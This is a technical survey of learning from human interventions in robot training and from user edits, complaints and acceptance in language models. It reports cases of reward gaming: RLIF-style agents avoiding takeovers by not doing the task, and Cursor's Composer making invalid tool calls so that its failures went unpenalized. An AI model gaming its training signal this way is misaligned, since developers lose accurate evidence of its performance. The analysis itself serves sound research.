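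HG-DAgger's habit of discarding the robot's own actions can backfire. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the retrained policy may behave so differently from the old one that it makes a new set of mistakes. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of data but gives them equal influence:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_I}\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_R}\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2 .$$

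D_I holds the operator's actions and D_R the rest of the data. If D_I has 1,000 frames and D_R has 9,000, each frame in D_I counts nine times as much as a frame in D_R. The researchers assume that people take over near "bottlenecks", where only a precise sequence of movements works, and give back control once the robot is through. On that assumption, the operator's frames show how to get through the hardest parts of the task, and the robot's frames keep the rest of its behavior stable.

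In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push a rod through a ring. The starting policy succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. Three rounds of corrections raised this to 75.3% with HG-DAgger and 87.3% with intervention-weighted regression. The two methods had collected different data, so the researchers also applied their loss to the HG-DAgger log, and again got 87.3%. The improvement therefore came mainly from how the method used the data. With three other operators and a coffee-machine task, the averages were 69.6% and 87.5%. (All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.)

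Sirius, from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also allows for the operator's reaction time. It sorts frames into four classes and chooses what share of training each class should have. The weight of a frame in class c is

$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where P(c) is the class's share of the log and P*(c) is its chosen share of training. An invented log of 10,000 frames shows the effect:

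| Class of frame | Frames in the log | Share of training | Weight of each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 1 |
| Operator in control | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 steps before a takeover | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Robot in control at other times | 6,500 | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius uses a window of 15 steps before each takeover because its operator took about two seconds to react. Operators who react faster or slower would need a different window. Sirius does not train the robot to copy what it did just before a takeover, whereas ValueFormer learns from those moments as examples of failure. Sirius treats the robot's actions at all other times as reasonable.

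Treating the frames before a takeover like any other robot frames made the policy worse. Performance also fell when the operator's frames were given more or less than half of the training. Liu and colleagues report that Sirius outperformed earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. However, each task had only one operator, and the real-robot results come from one training run per method.

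They also tested what to delete when storage is limited. In one task, keeping only the 500 runs with the most interventions, out of more than 3,000, worked at least as well as keeping everything. The runs with fewer interventions therefore seem to add little to policy training. The developer would still need them to measure how often the robot goes wrong, because the 500 runs greatly overrepresent problems.

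#### When HG-DAgger does better

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, got the opposite ranking. They compared several methods on two simulated tasks, each with four rounds of 25 corrected runs. These are the success rates after the last round:

| Task | HG-DAgger | Sirius | Copying all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving strawberries | 92.8% | 78.8% | 10.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio | 90.0% | 71.6% | 88.0% |

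In these simulations, a person decided when to intervene, but a motion-planning program made the corrections. HG-DAgger's main weakness is that it copies bad corrections, and the program probably made few of them. Copying all the data also meant copying the robot's mistakes, which may explain the collapse on the strawberry task.

The researchers then used HG-DAgger with human corrections on six real tasks, including packing books and making popcorn. The robots succeeded in 92–100% of 25 test runs per task. Adding the same number of full demonstrations instead produced success rates of 48–80%. To correct the robot, operators moved a set of "leader" arms that had been following the policy's commands, so the arms were already in the right position when an operator took over. In the study by Mandlekar and colleagues, operators controlled the robot by moving a smartphone. The quality of a person's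 corrections therefore probably depends on the controls as well as on the person's skill.

Retraining between rounds also helped. With HG-DAgger, four rounds of 25 runs gave success rates 3.6 and 10.0 percentage points higher than one batch of 100, because later corrections addressed the mistakes that remained. Mandlekar and colleagues found a gain of about 7% on their coffee task and no significant difference on the rod task.

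### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

A robot trained to copy its operator's corrections also learns their flaws. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. Copying her would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation earlier.

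RLIF therefore learns from the fact that she intervened. It uses reinforcement learning with a very simple reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the operator takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy learns to maximize the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.99 and an action makes a takeover 15 steps later inevitable, the action's value is −0.99¹⁵, or −0.86. If the robot could still avoid the takeover after that action, the value would be closer to 0. The developer doesn't have to choose a window of "bad" steps, because the learning algorithm identifies which earlier actions led to the takeover.

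The method keeps the operator's own actions in the data as experience, without assuming that they are good. It assumes that she is more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. In simulations, RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best version of DAgger, and its advantage grew as the corrections got worse. But the test favored RLIF, because the main simulated supervisor's decisions to intervene depended directly on how bad the robot's action was. When its own action was better by some margin, the supervisor intervened with a probability such as 95%.

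RLIF also has no other information about the goal. The lunar lander described earlier learned to avoid interventions by never landing, and a robot trained with RLIF could similarly learn to avoid them without doing its job.

### HIL-SERL and RECAP: adding a reward for the task

HIL-SERL, the method of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the robot a reward for completing the task, and uses corrections to help it find out how. *UniIntervene++* describes the bookkeeping. Every step goes into a store of recent experience, and the operator's corrections also go into a second store that initially holds demonstrations. Training draws on both. The robot estimates the value of each action from these examples, using the standard rule

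$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. A correction gets a high value only if it leads towards success, so HIL-SERL assumes much less about the operator than HG-DAgger does. In exchange, it needs a reliable way to detect success.

Training on corrections can also take a lot of the operator's time. *UniIntervene++* tested HIL-SERL on five real tasks and reported an average success rate of 83.67%, but with a human intervention rate of 54.03%. For folding towels, the intervention rate was 77%.

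Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, applied similar ideas to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their training method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with corrections from an operator, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure.
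2. A second model learns to estimate the value V of any moment, which represents the number of steps left until success. The researchers scale it so that 0 means finished and −1 is the lowest value.
3. The developer calculates the advantage of each action, which measures whether the next N steps went better than expected:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})\Big]-V(o_t).$$

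4. The policy trains on all the actions, with an extra input that marks each one as good or bad according to its advantage. Setting this input to "good" when the robot is working then produces better behavior.

Suppose the value model predicts that the robot needs 300 more steps. If it predicts 230 after the next 50 steps, the robot has saved 20 steps and the advantage is positive. If it predicts 280, the robot has wasted 30 steps and the advantage is negative. Sirius would ignore these wasted steps if a takeover followed and copy them otherwise, while RECAP can use them as examples of bad actions.

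A developer using this approach has to decide how to label the corrections themselves. Labeling every correction as good is simple, but it relies on the operator's skill as heavily as HG-DAgger does. Calculating each correction's advantage avoids this, but the labels then depend on the value model, which may be inaccurate in the unusual situations where people intervene.

RECAP more than doubled the work completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. However, these results come from the full method, which also learns from the robot's own practice, so they don't measure how much the corrections alone contributed.

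### How people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these assumptions about operators. Eight people who already knew how to control a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and corrected the arm with a 3D mouse. The sessions produced about 200,000 recorded steps, around 40,000 of them under human control.

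To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well. They used its estimates as the true value of each situation, V*(s), and of each action, Q*(s, a). For tasks with a single reward at the end, V* mainly reflects how many steps remain until success.

#### When people step in

Takeovers tended to follow a few steps in which V* had stopped rising or had fallen, as when a gripper keeps closing beside an object without picking it up. Measured by Q*, the robot's actions just before takeovers looked almost the same as its other actions, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

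This conflicts with MILE and with the simulated supervisors in RLIF, which both base the decision to intervene only on the current moment. It is also a problem for any method that attributes a takeover to the last action before it. RLIF's learning algorithm can reduce the problem by spreading the penalty over earlier steps.

The researchers trained participants in an "intervention protocol" and say that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the instructions mentioned progress, they may partly explain the result.

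#### How good the corrections are

The researchers compared each human action with the action the robot would have taken in the same situation. The human action had the higher value in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. These percentages are the purity of the inferred label "the operator's action was better than the robot's", and the lowest is barely better than chance.

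The robot also often made poor progress during whole takeovers. In 83.0% of them, it approached its goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1%, it ended further from the goal than it started. On a scale where 1 means the best possible action and 2 means that the task will take twice as long from there, corrections averaged 3.16 and full human demonstrations averaged 1.91. Part of this gap may arise because corrections happen in awkward positions.

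These figures depend on the reference policy's learned value estimates. The reference policy gets a perfect score by construction, and its estimates may be too low for actions it rarely tried. The 3.16 is also an average of ratios, so a few extra steps near the goal can change it a lot. The comparison between the human and the robot is more convincing because both are scored the same way, though the scoring could still favor whichever acts more like the reference policy.

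#### A different way of doing the task

Corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. The operator can't see which strategy the robot is developing, and might grasp an object from the left when the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps can work, but with a squared loss like the one in intervention-weighted regression, the best prediction for equal numbers of left and right movements is their average, which would send the gripper straight into the object.

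### A progress-based model of takeovers

Researchers often test new methods with simulated operators, because human supervision is slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues used their findings to build a more realistic one. Its probability of intervening at time t is

$$P(\text{takeover at } t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t<\delta\\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t\ge\delta,\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

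The model compares the value of the current situation with the value k steps earlier. If the change, Δ_t, is below the threshold δ, the operator intervenes with probability α. Otherwise, she intervenes with probability β. The researchers chose the k and δ that best predicted real takeovers, which were 9 steps and −0.158. For example, if the value falls from 0.60 to 0.40 over nine steps, the change is −0.20 and the probability is α. If it falls only to 0.55, the probability is β. Because the threshold is negative, the probability is also β when progress stalls, and it is α only after a clear loss of progress.

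On data set aside for testing, the model predicted 60.6% of real interventions, and 17.5% of its predicted interventions were real. A model based on the quality of single actions predicted 44.9%, and 11.4% of its predicted interventions were real. Progress is therefore the better predictor, but more than four out of five predictions are still wrong. The model is more useful for comparing training methods. The researchers ranked six methods by their success with four real supervisors, and the ranking was the same with the simulated operator. This was a fairly narrow test, because three of the six were closely related versions of the researchers' own method.

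### Q-OIL: corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions that an operator chose, but the task reward ultimately determines what works.

A bonus for the operator's steps could reward the mistake that preceded them, because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Suppose the robot jams a peg against the edge of a hole and the operator then takes over for ten steps. If each of her steps earns a bonus of 0.025 and γ is 0.99, the ten bonuses are worth about 0.24 at the moment of the jam. Once the robot had learned to imitate her recovery, jamming the peg could gain up to 0.24 in value, compared with 1 for completing the whole task.

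Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two separate value estimates. It repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the operator takes over when she wants to. The software records the task reward r for each step, and a bonus b if she was in control. It also saves her actions in a separate list.
2. The first value estimate, Q_task, ignores the bonus:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

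3. The second estimate, Q_opt, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the future from the first estimate:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{operator in control}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

4. The policy changes to favor actions with a high Q_opt. It also learns to copy the operator's actions to a limited extent, with a weight λ of about 0.1:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{corrections}}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

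In the example, each of the operator's ten steps gets a bonus of 0.025. Jamming the peg gets none, because the future term in step 3 comes from Q_task, which contains no bonuses. But neural networks generalize between similar situations, so a little of the bonus may still reach neighboring actions.

The bonus should have less influence as training continues, because steps the robot performs without help enter the data with no bonus and gradually outnumber the corrected ones. The researchers argue that the bonus therefore leaves no lasting bias. That holds only if interventions become very rare relative to all the stored data, which may not happen in a short training run.

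#### Gains and limits

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL performed best. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn either task in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. HIL-SERL did well in *UniIntervene++*, so the comparison is mainly evidence that Q-OIL learns faster.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training for these tasks, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

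The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The comparison method was the same except that it had no bonus:

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Time under human control (Q-OIL / no bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 | 18.1% / 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 | 10.7% / 23.8% |

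The difference on the first task is too large to be luck in the test attempts, but the difference on the second could easily be chance (p = 0.18). For the bottle task, the researchers describe a single training run per method, and another run might have turned out differently.

A simulated comparison supports using two value estimates. With both, success hardly changed as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, but performance fell as the bonus grew when there was only one. In a simple navigation game, the version with one estimate came to overvalue every place it had visited and got stuck before reaching the goal.

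Q-OIL still needs a reward for success, which many deployed systems don't have. The evidence about human behavior comes from eight experienced people and simulated tabletop tasks, so it may not apply to a driver on a motorway or a warehouse worker supervising several robots.

### Choosing a recipe for the operator

Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the skill of their simulated operator. With corrections from a perfect policy, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections came from a policy that completed the tasks only 42–58% of the time. Ai and colleagues used good corrections from a motion planner and found HG-DAgger best, which fits this pattern.

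Before choosing a method, a developer can ask each operator to do the whole task alone several times, using the same controls as for corrections. An operator's success rate is a rough guide to whether the robot should copy them. It may overstate how well they make corrections, since taking over in the middle of a failure is harder than starting fresh. Their ability to notice faults needs a separate test, such as watching a recording and saying when things go wrong, which the developer can compare with times someone has already marked.

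No study has compared all these methods with the same operators, so the table is a judgment based on the methods' assumptions and the results above.

| Operator | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notices faults early and corrects them well | HG-DAgger | The controls allow a smooth takeover |
| Corrects well, mostly at a few difficult points | Intervention-weighted regression | The robot's own actions are mostly worth copying |
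| Corrects well but reacts late | Sirius | Her delay is known and fairly constant |
| Notices faults reliably but corrects them badly | RLIF | Avoiding takeovers requires doing the task |
| Corrects unevenly, with plenty of time to supervise | HIL-SERL | The system can detect success |
| Corrects unevenly, with little time to supervise | Q-OIL | The system can detect success |
| One of many operators with different levels of skill | RECAP, with a calculated advantage for each correction | There are outcome labels and enough data for a good value model |
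| Often misses faults and corrects them badly | None of these; train on the task reward alone or find another operator | The robot can practice safely without her |

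## Training language models on what users accept, edit and reject

A person who rewrites part of a chatbot's email draft is correcting the chatbot, much like an operator who takes over a robot. Most users only complain in their next message, ignore a suggestion, or press a thumbs-up button. Developers have trained language models on all of these responses, with mixed results.

### Three ways to use an edit

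A single edited reply can serve as three kinds of training data, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026). Let x be the request and its context, y the model's reply, and y′ the user's edited version.

- **A text to imitate.** Training makes the model more likely to produce y′ in response to x.
- **A preference.** The user changed y into y′, so she presumably prefers y′. Training makes y′ more likely relative to y.
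- **A cost.** The size of the edit measures how bad y was. If a user changes 12 words of a 100-word email, the cost is 0.12. The developer trains a second model to predict this cost, then uses reinforcement learning to make it as low as possible.

For the preference version, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximizes

$$
\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).
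$$

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before training, σ converts any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref.

The three versions treat an unedited reply differently. Imitation counts it as a good example, and the cost version gives it a perfect score of zero. In the preference version, y and y′ are identical, so the two terms cancel and the reply has no effect on training. If a user sends an email without reading it, imitation and the cost version therefore train the model as if the email were fine, while the preference version is unaffected.

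Another weakness of using edit size as the label is that it need not match the edit's importance. Adding "not" to a sentence about whether a contract is binding counts as a much smaller edit than rewriting a friendly paragraph in a formal tone, even though the added word reverses the sentence's meaning.

#### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to edit replies toward ones that are more likely under the ideal policy. For example, if reply B is three times as likely as reply A under that policy, a user is three times as likely to turn A into B as B into A. They also assume that a user turns any reply directly into the best one with probability at least γ.

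Under these assumptions, editing moves the distribution of replies towards the ideal:

$$
\lVert \text{edited replies}-\text{ideal}\rVert\le(1-\gamma)\,\lVert \text{original replies}-\text{ideal}\rVert .
$$

The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of replies. Suppose the original model is 0.6 away from the ideal. If γ is 0.5, the edited replies are at most 0.3 away, but if γ is 0.1, they could be 0.54 away. A model that imitates the edits perfectly keeps this gap, however many edits it trains on.

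Preference training has no such floor, because it only requires data on which of two replies is better. However, the logged replies must cover enough of the alternatives that training might favor. The cost version suits cases where the cost is simple to predict and the original model already produces good replies fairly often.

#### What happened in the tests

The researchers tested the imitation and preference versions on email writing and summarization, with a language model playing the user. They left out the cost version because it was difficult to implement. The simulated user's hidden preferences depended on the kind of article, such as bullet points for one kind and a question-and-answer format for another. A "strong" user edited each reply to satisfy all the relevant preferences, while a "weak" user picked only a few to satisfy each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries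 and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user.

They also tried two combinations. The first adds the imitation objective to the preference objective during training. The second trains several models separately and chooses among them while people use them, according to how much editing each one has needed. At step t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$
\text{average edit cost}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{\text{number of times used}}}.
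$$

The second term lowers a model's score more when the model has written few replies, which makes it more likely to be chosen. Suppose α is 0.3 and t is 55. A model with an average cost of 0.40 over 50 replies scores 0.32. A model with an average cost of 0.55 over 4 replies scores 0.25, so it writes the next reply.

The table shows the average edit cost over 200 new requests. Lower is better, and it can exceed 1 if the user adds or replaces more text than the reply contained. The test user was always the strong user.

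| Training method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

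Imitation worked much better on summaries when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. With weak users, preference training did better than imitation on both tasks, although the imitation result for summaries varied a lot between runs. Preference training on strong users' summaries was worse than no training, possibly because DPO rewards only the gap between y′ and y, so the model can improve its score while making both less likely. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetitions before measuring the cost.

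Combining the objectives gave the best summaries by a wide margin but barely helped with emails when the edits came from weak users. Choosing among models during use was never the best option or a very bad one. The two combinations were almost equal on the researchers' measure of the worst shortfall in any setting, at 0.161 and 0.159. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the test user. The researchers did not test any of this with people, who might also edit in the wrong direction.

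### Code completion at Tencent

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested imitation of edits with real programmers. They worked on the code completion model in CodeBuddy, a Tencent product that over 10,000 of the company's developers used daily.

A programmer rarely edits a suggestion in one step, so the researchers had to work out what she finally wanted:

1. When the software requests a suggestion, it records the code just before and just after the cursor.
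2. It follows what appears between these two markers, whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else.
3. When she moves to another file or changes the markers themselves, it saves the code between them.
4. A language model cuts this code down to the part that would have made a suitable suggestion at the moment of the request.
5. Another check removes samples with errors, passwords or a mismatch between the code and the apparent need for it.

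For example, the model might suggest "result = 0" inside a function that adds up prices, and the programmer might end up with "result = sum(prices)". The programmer's line becomes the training label.

Sometimes a model should suggest nothing, for instance when the programmer is deleting code. Such moments are common, but a model trained on too many of them stopped making useful suggestions. With 50,000 samples, one sample with no suggestion for every ten others worked best.

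Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 25.0% with a model trained on conventional data and 37.6% with the new one. The share of users' code that the model generated rose less, from 36.1% to 40.6%. These results don't separate the effect of the edits from the effects of the filtering and the choice of sample lengths.

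Dong and colleagues treat the final code as ground truth, reasoning that programmers are responsible for making it work. They acknowledge that it may instead be a quick workaround. As with the agent-written code discussed earlier, a programmer's decision to keep code is weak evidence that it was safe.

### Complaints in chat

Chat users seldom edit a reply, but they often object to it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such complaints in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

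To find feedback on a larger scale, they used GPT-4o-mini. On the hand-labeled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback really were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. The labels in their training data would therefore be impure even if the users were always right.

Praise was also a risky label. When the researchers read examples from LMSYS, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, so training on praise would reinforce those answers.

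#### Using what the complaint says

The researchers then asked whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that somebody complained. From each collection, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. They had GPT-4o-mini write one set of new replies from the original request alone, and another from the request, the first reply and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies.

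They tested these models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Source of complaints and model trained | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
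| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Training Vicuna on replies that took account of complaints lowered its WildBench score below the 26.0 it had before any training.

Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't help on WildBench either. New replies to randomly chosen requests gave slightly better scores in three comparisons and clearly better scores in the fourth.

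Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests may state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

#### Problems that models don't find alone

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, challenge the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They asked models to improve a flawed reply with and without feedback, and measured how often the revision fixed the problem.

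In one experiment, the researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions and introduced four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. One altered database command, for instance, deleted all users instead of only the inactive ones. The other experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Model revising the reply | Introduced errors fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints addressed without feedback | With feedback |
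|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of introduced errors they fixed, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

The experiment with introduced errors is strong evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong and the feedback was correct by design. The results for real complaints are less certain. A model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written with access to the complaint. The model also agreed poorly with human annotators on this data, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the introduced errors.

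The researchers then had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of two revisions without seeing the feedback. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, the judge preferred that revision in only 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen. For introduced errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Judges seem to miss many of the problems that models fail to find by themselves, and to favor changes of style. Any study that relies on such judges would therefore underestimate how useful feedback is.

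#### How both findings can hold

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested giving the complaint to the model that had to respond to it, whereas Liu and colleagues tested training a model to give the improved reply to people who had not complained.

A complaint can help a model revise its response but do harm when developers train on the revision. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The model can use the complaint to write a better recipe for that user. But if developers pair the vegan recipe with the original request and train on it, the model learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give this example, and they removed such complaints before their experiment. A model classified only 48% of the real complaints as relevant to every user with the same request.

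Bias in the judges may explain part of the poor WildBench results, but is unlikely to explain all of them, because the same trained models improved on MT-Bench when scored by the same kind of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but did not test this.

The obvious remedy is to sort complaints before training. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and sorts them into three categories. A "fix" is a part that a reply must satisfy to be fully correct, such as a factual correction or a length limit in the original request. A "specification" is a part that a fully correct reply could leave unmet, such as a wish for an analogy about kitchens. The third category covers parts that offer nothing to learn, such as a new request for a poem.

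Fixes train one component of the system, which changes the model's default behavior. Specifications train another component, which reads each new request and draft reply and decides whether a refinement applies. The system performed well on two benchmarks, but it depends on the model sorting the complaints correctly.

The user corrections that could teach a model most are also the hardest to judge. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "signal-or-noise dilemma". If a correction is close to what the model has already learned, the model can probably identify it as sensible. If it is very different, the user may know something the model hasn't learned or may be wrong, and the model can't distinguish the two cases.

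Their method has the model predict what users will want and compares that prediction with what they asked for. When the two are close, the developer trains a component directly on improved replies. When they are far apart, the developer instead uses the complaints to train a separate critic that suggests changes to a draft. This limits the damage from bad complaints because they influence the model's answers less directly, but only outside evidence, such as a test or an audit, can show which of the surprising complaints were right.

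### Acceptance as a reward: Cursor Tab

Users of Tab, the autocomplete system in Cursor's code editor, give a simpler response. They either press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company turned these responses into a reward.

Suppose the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

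$$
0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.
$$

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so Tab gets more reward by showing the first and withholding the second. Rewards of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection would set the threshold at any other value τ. Choosing 25% implies that one accepted suggestion is worth the distraction of three rejected ones.

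Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

Training then follows the policy gradient, which shows how to change the model to increase its average reward:

$$
\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big].
$$

Here s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion (or the decision to show nothing), and R is the reward. Training makes accepted suggestions more likely in similar situations and rejected ones less likely. The average must be taken over the current model's suggestions, so responses to earlier versions are of limited use. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the responses took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so even a short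 period supplied plenty of data.

#### What a higher accept rate means

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Cursor didn't publish the original rate, but if programmers had accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions before the change, they would accept about 253 of 790 after it, and rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. Tab improved mainly by interrupting people less often with suggestions they didn't want.

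The accept rate alone doesn't measure how much a model helps, because a model can raise it by withholding all suggestions except those most likely to be accepted. Suppose a programmer has a 90% chance of accepting a suggestion at each of 10 moments and a 30% chance at each of 90 others. If the model makes suggestions only at the first 10, she accepts 9 on average, a rate of 90%. If it makes all 100, she accepts 36 on average, so the rate falls to 36% even though she accepts four times as many suggestions.

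Training on Cursor's reward would favor the more helpful model, which would earn 11 in total, over the cautious one, which would earn 6.5. A developer who compared the two by accept rate would wrongly choose the cautious one. The acceptance and generation rates that Dong and colleagues call impossible to game offer some protection against a model that produces too little, but only when used together.

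Acceptance also has the weaknesses of any approval. When Tab shows nothing, there is no way to tell from the log whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model stops making suggestions in some kind of file, it gets no new evidence if they later become worth making there.

### Composer: rewards from whole tasks

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so a user's response to it can reflect a whole piece of work. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can turn these responses into rewards and produce a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor releases each version to users only if standard tests show no serious decline.

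In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the method produced these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three measures moved in the right direction. Including complaints as well as kept edits helps, because a model that merely discouraged users from checking its work might improve only the figure for kept edits. However, Cursor gives no margins of error, and both quality measures depend on users noticing what is wrong.

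#### Two ways the reward failed

Composer uses "tool calls" to read files and run commands. Cursor originally dropped any example with an invalid tool call from the training data, so an invalid call could never bring a penalty. If Composer had a 30% chance of completing a task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, trying would have an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call would in effect receive 0. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

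This is another form of the selection problem from earlier sections. Which cases got labels depended on the model's own behavior, and training led the model to remove its failures from the sample.

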